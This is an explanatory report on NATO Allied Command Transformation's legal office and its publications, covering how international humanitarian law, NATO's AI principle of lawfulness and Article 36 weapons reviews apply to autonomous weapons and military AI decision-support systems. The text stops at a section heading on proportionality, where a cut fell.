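# NATO Allied Command Transformation's legal work on international humanitarian law and military AI

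## ACT's legal office, its publications and the law they discuss

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 states, has two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations runs the alliance's operations from SHAPE, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, near Mons in Belgium. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, Virginia, works on the concepts, doctrine, training and equipment that allied forces will need in future wars. For more than a decade, that work has covered machines and software that take over tasks from soldiers, such as flying aircraft, sorting imagery, proposing targets and, in some designs, choosing them.

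International humanitarian law (IHL), which many military writers call the law of armed conflict, limits how states may fight. Its main treaties are older than most military artificial intelligence (AI) but still apply to it. Lawyers at ACT, and outside lawyers whom ACT has published, have written about how the treaties apply, mostly in signed opinion rather than NATO policy. In 2021 the member governments adopted, as NATO policy, six principles of responsible use for AI in defence, with lawfulness first. Both kinds of text can appear under NATO's name, so it helps to know who wrote each one and with what authority.

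### The lawyers

The Norfolk headquarters of NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is called HQ SACT, after its commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation. Its Office of the Legal Advisor belongs to a group of staff advisers that also includes the political adviser, the gender adviser and the financial controller. ACT described the office's work in 2026, when it advertised for a new head. The office provides legal services throughout the command, including its training and lessons-learned centres in Norway, Poland and Portugal. It also advises the commander and staff on NATO rules and on international and national law. Most of its duties, such as handling agreements with host countries, contracts, discipline, claims, lawsuits, visas and tax exemptions, would be familiar to counsel for any large employer with staff abroad. ACT counted five legal posts in Norfolk and seven more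 in Norway, Belgium and Poland.

Two of the office's duties concern warfare. It supplies lawyers to exercises and experiments so that training takes account of legal doctrine, and it advises on the legal implications of whatever HQ SACT produces, which could include a concept for using AI. Its listed duties do not include reviewing new weapons, which international law requires states to do. ACT also wants a head of office who will speed up change "by removing legal friction". This is an ordinary thing to ask of in-house counsel, but it is a reason not to read the office's output as if it came from a court.

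ACT's legal office is easy to confuse with two others, both called the Office of Legal Affairs. One is at SHAPE. According to *ACO Legal Advisor*, NATO's notice for the post that leads it, its work centres on operations: rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use force), detention, contracting and immunities. A question about an AI tool in a live NATO operation would presumably go there first. The other is at NATO headquarters in Brussels, within the civilian International Staff. Its then director, Steven Hill, and his colleague David Lemétayer wrote an article on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, subtitled "A NATO View". ACT's lawyers in Norfolk have less occasion to present their work as a NATO view.

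### The *NATO Legal Gazette*

That article appeared in ACT's own journal, the *NATO Legal Gazette*, which ACT describes as educational outreach for the alliance's large legal community. ACT's lawyers in Norfolk produce it with those of Staff Element Europe, an ACT outpost that shares SHAPE's site in Mons. The Gazette is about twenty years old. Most contributors are military and civilian lawyers who work for NATO or for the governments of member and partner nations, but some are academics or private practitioners.

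The legal office edits the *NATO Legal Gazette* itself. Petra Ochmannova, deputy legal adviser at the Mons outpost, was editor-in-chief of *NATO Legal Gazette, Issue 32* (2013). Sherrod Lewis Bumgardner, also in Mons, edited Issue 41. By Issue 43, the editor was Robert Gray Bracknell, a retired US Marine Corps lawyer in Norfolk.

In 2013 the Gazette's editors warned that it was not a formal NATO document and "may not represent" official positions. Under the firmer disclaimer in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Legal Aspects of Innovation* (2020), which is Issue 41, the Gazette does not represent the official opinions of NATO or of individual nations "unless specifically stated", and HQ SACT neither endorses the content nor guarantees its accuracy. It is therefore wrong to cite a Gazette article as the view of either NATO or ACT. An article's weight depends on its reasoning and its author's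 experience, which can be considerable when the author has spent years advising a NATO commander.

Since 2013 most issues of the *NATO Legal Gazette* have had a theme, including relations with the European Union, NATO's legal cornerstones, cyber operations, training and exercises, cultural property, environmental protection, innovation, space and climate. One issue, Issue 41 of October 2020, directly addresses AI weapons. Two of its eight articles concern autonomous weapons. Theodora Vassilika Ogden wrote on responsibility and liability, and Major Gregg Curley of the US Marine Corps argued for what he called a pragmatic approach. The preface, by the retired US Army lawyers Geoffrey and Gary Corn, also discusses the subject. A copy of Issue 37 includes a related article on cyberspace operations and new military technologies that is missing from ACT's summary of that issue.

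In July 2026 ACT's list of Gazette issues still ended at Issue 43, on climate. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* (2026) reported on an article about cyber operations by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, due in Issue 44. Kasper and Veersalu collected the legal positions that governments have published and found that 17 allies had issued their own, ten more were covered only by a common European Union declaration, and five had published nothing. They think the allies could now turn this material into an agreed NATO position. Even in cyber law, where governments have been declaring their views for years, the alliance had no such position, and a Gazette article could only gather what states had said.

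### Conferences

NATO's lawyers have also met in person. Albania's defence ministry hosted them in 2012, as Georgina Dietrich reported in the *NATO Legal Gazette*, and Estonia's hosted them in Tallinn in June 2013. The Tallinn meeting was the eighth annual conference and drew a record 142 participants. Its topic was "Responding to Change – Legal Challenges in the Future Security Environment", and the *Gazette* printed contributions from NATO's legal adviser in Brussels, a former ACT legal adviser and the United Nations' assistant secretary-general for legal affairs. Despite that topic, ACT mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons in its outline of the proceedings. None of the *Gazette*'s next eleven regular issues was a conference issue.

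In *Registrations Open* (2025), the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which has its own lawyers, announced a roundtable in Brussels that May on the legal implications of AI in defence. According to the agency, ACT lawyers gave presentations at the first of its events, where the panels dealt with cybersecurity regulation, cloud services and satellites.

The most active venue in 2026 was again in Tallinn, where the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research and training centre, held its annual conference in May. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) grew out of talks given there, and its editors are preparing a book on the same subject for Oxford University Press as part of the centre's research. The conference, symposium and book are not the work of ACT's legal office.

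### The autonomy project

ACT made its largest contribution to the law of autonomous weapons through the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a joint military capabilities programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. HQ SACT led the programme's work on autonomous systems in 2013 and 2014. In *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, Kuptel and Williams (2014) turned the results of five studies into guidance for policymakers. HQ SACT led the studies on the meaning of autonomy and on military operations, and led the study of ethics and human factors jointly with the United States. The Czech Republic led the technology study. Switzerland, which is not a NATO member, led the legal study and relied on a panel of international experts.

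The panel's main finding was that existing international law does not forbid a state to hand military functions to an autonomous system, provided that the system can be used in full compliance with that law. Kuptel and Williams presented the whole document as a recommendation, which did not necessarily reflect the views of any participating nation or organisation.

Williams and Scharre then collected thirteen chapters in a book, *Autonomous Systems*, some by members of the original project and some by newcomers. HQ SACT's Capability Engineering and Innovation Division published it, but the chapters on law were written by people outside the command: Roberta Arnold, a Swiss military magistrate; Rebecca Crootof, a doctoral student at Yale; and Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine who had worked as a forward air controller in Afghanistan and was writing a doctorate on targeting. General Jean-Paul Paloméros,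 who then led ACT, wrote in the foreword that he hoped for wide debate. The chapters are not doctrine; according to the book's disclaimer, the opinions are "solely those of the contributors". HQ SACT returned to taxonomy and law in a separate paper in 2018.

### What "autonomous" means

Kuptel and Williams refused to define an "autonomous system". They argued that no machine governs itself, and that a machine may have a vast number of functions, only a few of which run without a human. Calling the whole machine autonomous is a little like calling a modern aircraft "radio-enabled". They instead defined *autonomous functioning* as a system, platform or piece of software completing a task without human intervention, through behaviour that arises as its programming interacts with its surroundings. An automated function has fixed inputs, rules and outputs and is largely predictable. They wanted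 policymakers to ask how much control people keep and what type of decision they hand over. In the book, Williams proposed the phrase "system with autonomous functions".

NATO's official glossary later defined an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters. Under this definition, the system draws on acquired knowledge and a changing awareness of its situation, and its course of action may be unpredictable. The definition attributes decisions to the machine as a whole, which the project had avoided.

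The choice of definition determines what a legal rule covers. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches a stored list arguably functions autonomously, because it finishes its task without human help and where it strikes depends on what it meets. Someone could object that matching a signal to a list is a fixed rule, and therefore only automation. The munition fits the glossary's definition less well, because it has little that anyone would call situational awareness. A government that promised to restrict "autonomous" weapons in the glossary's sense could therefore keep it in service. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared definitions used by states and by organisations including NATO, and found that each emphasises different features and so leads to a different treatment of the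 legal questions. They thought this variety harmed understanding and agreement.

Much of the legal debate uses the narrower term *autonomous weapon system*, which avoids some of the trouble. It means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This includes the radar-hunting munition, but not an aircraft that navigates by itself and fires only when a pilot gives the order. It also excludes a *decision-support system*, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person then takes, though that person must still obey every rule described below.

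### The rules

The main written source of the four IHL rules that matter most here is Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but the core of these rules still binds them as customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Part of this task is recognition, which software can do well or badly. If a program has learned to label every pickup truck as an army vehicle, a commander who relies on it without further checks risks attacking civilians.

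*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Levelling an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof would break the rule. The case is much harder if the basement holds the headquarters of an offensive, and the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

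Disagreement about machines is sharpest on this point. In the preface to *Legal Aspects of Innovation*, the Corns report that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to decide more accurately and predictably than humans, while critics doubt that AI will ever be able to make judgements that depend so heavily on context. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a tester can measure how often a program mistakes a bus for a tank, but there is no agreed standard for scoring its proportionality judgements. Kuptel and Williams wanted humans to keep making such judgements until machines could make them reliably, which in 2014 they considered far beyond the technology.

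*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians: verify the target, choose the weapon and timing carefully, give a warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For example, a force that can destroy a bridge equally well at three in the morning or at rush hour should do it at three, when fewer civilians are likely to be on it. Nobody can call off an autonomous weapon that has no radio link, so its commander has to take more of the precautions before launch, such as confining it to a small area and a short time. Under Kuptel and Williams's test, which does not require perfection, commanders and operators must fully understand how the system responds and have reasonable grounds to use it in that particular environment.

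The last rule concerns the weapon itself rather than how it is used. IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because no one can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. The usual example is Germany's V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen building in it. IHL also bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, such as those designed to wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which worsen the injury without giving the attacker any advantage. Autonomy matters mainly for the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A weapon would be unlawful in itself if its software could not tell soldiers from civilians in any setting where forces might use it. If the software worked among warships on the open sea but failed in a crowded port, the weapon would not be indiscriminate by nature, and the lawfulness of each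 attack would depend on where the commander sent it.

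## What NATO's principle of lawfulness requires

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, sets out six principles of responsible use. Under the principle of lawfulness, NATO and its members promise that any AI application will be "developed and used in accordance with national and international law". The principle mentions IHL and human rights law in particular, followed by the words "as applicable".

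### The wording

The phrase *developed and used* extends the principle to AI that is not yet in service. The rules on attacks bind forces in an armed conflict, so apart from the duty to review new weapons, IHL has little bearing on a program that a contractor is still writing. But the allies' commitment covers the applications they develop or consider for deployment, at the various stages of their life cycles. It also covers all types of AI, including programs that schedule aircraft maintenance, sort job applications or identify tanks.

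*National and international law* adds each ally's own statutes, such as those on privacy or on what a ministry may buy. *Human rights law* matters because armed forces also use AI in peacetime, when most of IHL does not apply, and because it can protect people whom IHL leaves out. Liivoja (2025) observes in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* that IHL does not protect soldiers from their own side's unreliable equipment. Courts have indicated, however, that inadequate equipment may breach the right to life if it contributes to a soldier's death.

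Liivoja reads the last phrase, *as applicable*, as a hedge on human rights law, though grammatically it could also qualify IHL. Either way, the allies promised to obey the law that already binds each of them without settling what that law is.

### Political force and later strategies

The North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, adopted the principles by consensus, so the commitment comes from the allies rather than from ACT. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), considers the principles politically but not legally binding, because the states that agreed to them did not mean to create new legal obligations. A court could hold an ally only to the law behind the principle of lawfulness, not to the principle itself. But consensus makes the principles harder to change than a national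 policy, which one government can rewrite alone.

ACT was involved earlier. In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, Hill (2020) recalls informal workshops on new technology in 2018 and 2019. ACT organised the second one for NATO's ambassadors and military representatives. One conclusion was that allies might wish to discuss the legal implications at NATO. Hill had just left his post as NATO's legal adviser and gave his personal views.

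In its 2022 autonomy implementation plan, NATO applied the six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems. For lethal autonomous weapons, it also committed to aligning with guiding principles that the parties to a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019. Under those guiding principles, IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems. This second commitment covers weapons that don't use AI, such as a munition that matches radar signals to a stored list. IHL would still apply to such a munition even though it would arguably fall outside the six principles.

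NATO's 2024 revised AI strategy lists the same six principles by name and does not reword lawfulness. Its additions are mostly practical: attention to generative AI, assessment templates, review processes, and facilities for testing whether forces can use an application safely and in line with the principles. Testers cannot establish whether a later attack would be lawful, because that depends on circumstances they will not see.

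### Whether the principle adds anything

States must obey the law with or without an AI strategy, and under the strategy's terms the principles "do not affect or supersede" existing obligations. The United States, Britain and Singapore do not list lawfulness as a separate principle in their national AI principles, but Liivoja finds that all three explicitly or implicitly accept the duty to obey the law. The British defence ministry promises in the policy paper accompanying its principles that its AI will always comply with applicable law. Since these states have the duty without listing the principle, NATO's inclusion of it presumably creates no new duty.

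Vestner called NATO's principle "unique" among lists of this kind in his Lieber Institute post. That is true compared with the national lists, but Liivoja finds lawfulness in some form in every multinational text in his comparison, including the 2019 guiding principles, which predate NATO's. The difference makes sense, because a ministry drafting rules for its own staff can take the law for granted, but governments drafting together have reason to write it down.

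The case for reading the principle more broadly rests on its scope. Suppose a defence ministry buys a program to sort drone footage. Few people would call it a weapon, so it might never come before a weapons lawyer. Under NATO's principle, someone should still ask whether the ministry may lawfully hold the footage, and what would follow if analysts began using the results to pick targets. According to Vestner, such principles can also guide states in applying general rules to AI, set technical conditions for obeying those rules, and hold forces to a higher standard than the law does. They might eventually contribute to new customary law, though he found that neither the necessary state practice nor the belief in a legal duty had yet developed.

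Liivoja takes a middle position: obeying the law is necessary for responsible use but not sufficient, and the other principles may help to interpret the law. Nobody can take constant care to spare civilians without knowing what a system can and cannot do, so explainability describes something that lawful conduct needs in practice, even though no rule of IHL requires a soldier to understand the physics of a bullet. Governability goes beyond the law, because a system prone to friendly fire breaks no rule of IHL but would do poorly under that principle.

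The sceptics are therefore right about legal duty. The practical gain is that the allies have promised to consider whether systems are lawful earlier, and to do so for many more of them.

Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, worries that policy language can weaken the law. The main example is "bias mitigation", NATO's sixth principle, which commits allies to taking steps to minimise unintended bias. International law prohibits discrimination absolutely and obliges states to eliminate it, so a promise to reduce it sounds like a lower standard. One reply is that engineers use "bias" more broadly than lawyers use "discrimination". For example, a program that mistakes tractors for tanks in snow is biased without discriminating against anyone. Another reply is that the principles leave existing obligations intact, so an ally that has reduced bias but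 still discriminates has broken the law. The lawfulness principle may be most useful legally as a safeguard against treating the other five principles as a substitute for the law. Liivoja shares some of this concern and wants drafters to distinguish legal requirements from measures that help a state comply and from those that are only prudent.

### Allies under different law

Hill quotes Peter Olson, an earlier NATO legal adviser, who wrote that the alliance expects each state in an operation to act lawfully within the framework that applies to it. NATO does not require its members to follow one common body of law. The words "as applicable" in the principle of lawfulness extend this approach to AI.

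In *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, Hill's colleague Marsan, also writing in a personal capacity, described widely differing legal views among the allies, especially on the use of data. She thought shared values still allowed a kind of "legal interoperability", and even considered the diversity a relative strength. Hill was less confident. He saw a real risk that governments meant different things by the vocabulary their national AI strategies shared. The 2021 strategy, which came after both wrote, added another shared phrase but did not remove that risk. Past conduct can't settle much either, because there is very little state practice with this technology, as Marsan pointed out.

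Suppose the United States and a European ally share a program that recommends targets, and only the European ally is party to Additional Protocol I. The program finds two fuel depots of similar military value and ranks the one beside a village first because aircraft can reach it sooner. The customary rules on proportionality and precautions bind both states, but their other duties may differ. Under Article 57(3) of the Protocol, an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, so the European ally should choose the other depot. The United States never accepted that duty by treaty, and lawyers dispute how far customary law imposes it.

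The two might also disagree about what belongs on the list. In the US view, military objectives include some objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil installations whose exports pay for the fighting. Many other states want a closer link to military action. Because this dispute is about interpretation, it would continue even if the United States joined the Protocol.

Each ally could follow NATO's principle by using the program within the law applicable to it. But European officers could not automatically adopt a list that American officers had approved. The developers could build in national settings, or the allies could agree to apply the strictest law among them, which would rule out some options that the United States considers lawful. Otherwise each ally's lawyers would have to check the output again, which would take up some of the time that the program saves.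 Hill also found no agreed transatlantic approach to many of the legal questions about data, so the European ally might not be free to hand over the records that the program needs.

Policy has since diverged as well. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, a research institute in Tallinn, European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep to the agreed principles. The second Trump administration then set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy and prioritised speed because of competition with China. Buying AI quickly is not unlawful, and IHL still binds the United States. But the principles are a political commitment, so European governments would have no legal remedy under them if American suppliers stopped designing weapons to meet them.

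### From the principle to the target

Officers who plan attacks use NATO's joint targeting doctrine. In the book that Williams and Scharre edited for HQ SACT, Mark Roorda used the 2008 edition of that doctrine to show where the law applies in the targeting process. He was writing about autonomous weapons, several years before the allies adopted the principle of lawfulness.

The process begins with governments. The North Atlantic Council gives the commander strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as transport or electric power. A set may include civilian installations, but forces may attack only those that qualify as military objectives. Six phases follow:

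1. Staff turn the commander's goals into intended effects. They may plan to destroy an enemy unit, but for civilians only non-violent effects, such as informing them, are open.
2. They develop individual targets, check the intelligence, and validate each target against the law and the rules of engagement. The choice between the two fuel depots would come up here.
3. They compare the available weapons and discard any that would cause excessive civilian harm. They may also discard a weapon if another would cause less.
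4. The commander matches a weapon to a target and sets limits on its use, with stricter ones if the unit may not be able to ensure compliance by itself.
5. The unit repeats this work in tactical detail, down to the time of day, the direction of attack and the way the munition fragments. Its commander approves the attack, and the unit carries it out while continuing to take precautions.
6. Staff assess the results. If they consider a second strike, they must reassess the earlier questions.

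Roorda attached most weight to a moment in the fifth phase that he called the central decision, after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires without further orders, it is the launch, however long the search then takes. Whoever makes the decision must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful, given the situation, the way the weapon works, the quality of the intelligence and anything that might change in the meantime.

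Roorda concluded that the weapon itself does not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality. The law applies to the effects of human decisions, including the decision about where to use a crude weapon. He also noted that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because they understand less well how the sophisticated one will react.

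### When software does the staff work

Roorda was answering critics who worried about the weapon at the end of the process. Much military AI is now used earlier in that process, in decision-support systems that help staff find and nominate targets. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) draw on reports about Lavender and Gospel, two such systems that Israeli forces used in Gaza. They argue that both could in principle have passed a formal weapons review, and that the greater problem was how forces used them, because producing many targets quickly encourages people to rely on outputs that nobody has verified.

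Press reports about Israeli forces expose a weakness in Roorda's account, although Israel is not a NATO member and the reports cannot establish how an allied headquarters would behave. The officer who makes the central decision has to judge the accuracy of the intelligence. If a program nominated the target and a colleague had half a minute to validate it, a person has taken part in every phase without anyone exercising much legal judgement.

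Assaad and Dorsey also describe how the American Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Legal approval for the first use would not necessarily cover the second. The words *developed and used* give an ally reason to repeat the legal check when the use changes, even if nobody has built a new weapon.

Roorda's argument still holds in a narrower form. He claimed only that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if states followed steps like NATO's and people kept making the critical decisions. A force that reduces validation to a formality does not meet his condition. Assaad and Dorsey agree with him that the legal duty rests on people, and want those people to have the authority to question or override the software, particularly when time is short. A headquarters could satisfy Roorda's list of phases on paper, so a better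 test is how much time and information each person had.

NATO now has its own Maven, an AI-enabled platform that connects command-and-control systems across NATO. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) says the system reached that stage on 22 June 2026. The centre, which belongs to ACT, used it in an exercise to automate scripting and the opposing forces' responses. NATO's security board has accredited the system for the classified network, and the project's director said that this allowed its use in missions as well as exercises. The announcement does not mention the six principles or a legal assessment, though NATO may have made one without publicising it.

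### The review board and the certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO established in 2022 with one nominee from each nation, is responsible for putting the principles into practice. The board produces toolkits and was to write a certification standard. Managers of AI projects within NATO's own organisation must periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Member states may choose whether to adopt the board's products, and the board must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. Self-assessment is a particularly weak check on lawfulness, since a project manager usually wants the project to proceed and may not be a lawyer.

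The standard was the most concrete of the planned products. NATO (2023) announced in February 2023 that work on it had begun and would finish by the end of the year. It was meant to help industry and institutions keep new projects in line with international law, but NATO singled out governability, traceability and reliability for practical checks, which are easier to test than compliance with the law. NATO also planned a process standard, which certifies how a team builds and manages a system. Such a standard could require a lawyer's approval at fixed points and whenever the system's use changes, but it could not certify that two allies may both lawfully bomb the same depot.

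NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard since. In May 2024, almost five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from the alliance's headquarters, still listed translating the principles into standards among the board's aims. The revised strategy that year again called for more standards and review processes.

The board's founding summary does not mention a role for ACT. ACT's only visible link to the standard is its *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), a copy of the February announcement on its website. But as part of NATO's organisation, ACT would have to assess its AI projects against the principles. Its lawyers in Norfolk would be the obvious people to ask about the first principle, lawfulness.

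## Legal review of AI-enabled weapons before use

Each state is responsible for the legal review of its new weapons, and checking an AI project against NATO's principles does not replace that review. When governments negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to judge whether new weapons were lawful. The idea did not win wide support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Article 36 of the treaty instead requires each party to review its own weapons. NATO and ACT are not parties and do not approve weapons on the allies' behalf. If ten parties to the Protocol buy the same armed drone, each must review it.

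### What Article 36 requires

A party must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The drafters did not define the key terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) works out what these terms mean for AI.

A *weapon* is an instrument for carrying out attacks, together with the parts that make the attack possible. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because its parts work in an unbroken sequence, from spotting a rocket to intercepting it. *Means of warfare* also covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He therefore includes the targeting programs Lavender and Gospel, even though people make the final targeting decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft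 navigate. A *method* is a general way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a European ministry might have to review a targeting program that the Pentagon would not.

The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. An early review can be light, and a late one can be short if earlier reviews found no problem. A police surveillance program comes under Article 36 once a government decides it would be useful in war.

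States may choose who reviews their weapons. Some have standing committees, but a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser, could conduct the review. Buchan doubts that a commander could review complex AI, because reviewers must understand how engineers trained and tested the system and may need the manufacturer's help. Reviewers also need to know more than IHL, because the review covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law, though not ethics or value for money.

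The reviewer first decides whether Article 36 applies, then looks for a specific rule that bans or restricts the weapon, and finally turns to general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every way someone might misuse it.

A legal review can approve a weapon with limits on its use. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can approve it for use in the first set of conditions and give commanders a checklist. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks people to their homes, he thinks the reviewer should warn of the danger to families and neighbours, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike,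 and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

Under this model, the conditions set in a legal review go into the operating procedures or rules of engagement, so the review is a source of advice to commanders for as long as they use the weapon.

### States outside the treaty

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also binds non-parties as customary law. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, and international courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom. But so few states remain outside the Protocol that their conduct can hardly show whether they feel bound anyway. Most parties also appear to ignore the duty, so their membership is weak evidence of a general practice.

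Buchan knows of only two non-parties that review weapons, the United States and Israel. Türkiye, the other NATO ally outside the Protocol, is not on his list. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a customary duty. Gregg Curley, a Marine Corps lawyer, states in a *NATO Legal Gazette* footnote that the United States accepts Article 36 as customary law. But Buchan shows that the United States said in United Nations talks that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". The Pentagon conducts its reviews as a matter of policy.

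Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also bind the United States and Türkiye, requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a duty to review weapons from this, and Buchan agrees, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it never checks the weapons it gives its soldiers. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it requires a review only before forces use the weapon, and only against IHL. The United States would therefore have to examine an autonomous weapon before fielding it, but not when engineers first studied the idea.

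### Few reviews, and little to check them against

In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Legal Aspects of Innovation*, Theodora Vassilika Ogden, a former legal intern at ACT's headquarters, described the weaknesses of the legal review system. States need not publish their reviews, and most keep them secret. They have little guidance on how to conduct reviews, and no international body checks whether they conduct them. An ally might ignore its own strict procedures, and its partners would have trouble finding out.

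Ogden wrote that only 15 to 20 of the 174 parties conducted their own reviews. She dated the figure to 2010, although the ICRC page she linked to is from October 2016. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also knew of very few states with a formal procedure. Buchan (2026) gives the number as "fewer than 20", but takes it from a 2019 article. The true number could be higher, since a state can review its weapons without telling anyone. Still, there is no sign that the spread of military AI has led many more states to conduct reviews.

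Many buyers rely on the seller's review, but Buchan says this does not discharge their own duty to review the weapon. The seller may have different treaty obligations or may have assumed a different use, and its claims about accuracy may be wrong. Britain conducts its own review even of equipment that another state's forces already use. A sensible compromise for small allies might be to do the legal analysis themselves using the seller's test data, if the seller agrees to share it.

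ACT addressed the subject six years before Ogden's article. In their policy guidance, Kuptel and Williams recommended that states establish and maintain review processes for every autonomous system they develop or acquire. They also urged states to agree on how forces must use such systems to comply with the law, and to consider building means of auditing, verification and data retention into them.

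Ogden made the last point more strongly. She argued that a system must be "readable", meaning that a user can check a log afterwards to see what it did and why, and that an unreadable system would almost certainly fail its review. Article 36 does not mention logs, so she is predicting how reviewers will behave. Recording why a system did something is also much harder than recording what it did. A log can show that the software labelled a vehicle as a tank with 94% confidence, but the engineers may still be unable to explain the label. Such a log would still help investigators, and it would help reviewers decide whether the weapon needs another review.

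### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and it is fairly clear when a hardware change makes a weapon new. Ogden's example is the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guidance kit that turns an unguided bomb into a satellite-guided one. The kit by itself is not a weapon, but a bomb fitted with it is a new weapon and needs a review. She found no equally clear rule for software, and thought states should test and review autonomous weapons at every stage, from first research to routine maintenance.

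Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle. Buchan argues that the law does not require continuous review, but does require a new review after a material change. For example, a program that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone that becomes lighter to save fuel does not. A change in the law can also require a new review, for example if the state joins a treaty on autonomous weapons.

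Buchan's test fits the treaty better, since a weapon does not continually become new. But it works best when someone decides to change the weapon. A system that keeps learning in the field can change materially without anyone ordering an update. So even on the narrower view, a state that fields such a system needs to monitor it regularly to know when another review is due. It would be simpler to forbid the system to learn between approved updates.

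### Curley's test

Curley proposed approving autonomous weapons by a standard he called *de facto compliance*. A state would first restrict where and how the weapon may operate. It would then have to show that the weapon breaks the law less often than a human would under those conditions. Under this standard, a weapon that passes is reasonable to use, and Curley thinks there is then a moral imperative to use it.

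He also proposed several safeguards. The weapon would not engage by default, and only a precise match with every criterion could override that. It would return to this default if it malfunctioned or lost a sensor. Software that learns could add criteria for firing but never remove any. Commanders would add a further margin of safety by limiting the area, running time, fuel or payload.

Curley's main example is a sentry in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, a strip about 160 miles long and 2.5 miles wide. It is full of mines, wire and warning signs, so a civilian is unlikely to wander in. If a person there also wears a North Korean uniform, carries a firearm and has not raised their arms, Curley considers that a human sentry could reasonably fire. He sees no reason for the answer to change if software applies the same criteria. A machine could even spend longer on spoken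 warnings or non-lethal rounds, since it does not fear for its life. South Korea has a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, but according to Curley it keeps a human in the loop.

The example is persuasive about civilians but less so about soldiers whom the law protects. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that a combatant becomes protected by clearly expressing an intention to surrender. Raising the arms is only one way to do this. A defector might wave a cloth with a rifle still slung over his shoulder, and a wounded man who has stopped fighting may be unable to lift his arms. Both would meet all of Curley's criteria for a target. The criteria also fail together, because fog that hides the cloth will also blur the uniform and the rifle.

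Kuptel and Williams noted that human rights law can govern the guarding of an area outside armed conflict, so a sentry may need a second set of rules for this use. That law allows deadly force only because of what a person is doing, not because the person wears a uniform, and only after lesser means have failed.

Curley's comparison also does not settle the legal question, because under Article 36 the reviewer must decide whether the weapon's use would be unlawful, not whether a soldier would do worse. Tired conscripts may often shoot the wrong people, but a machine is not lawful merely because it does so slightly less often. The comparison must also define error carefully. Wrongly shooting a civilian and wrongly letting a soldier pass are both mistakes, but only the first violates IHL, and a combined score could hide an increase in the first if the second became less common.

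### Proportionality as arithmetic

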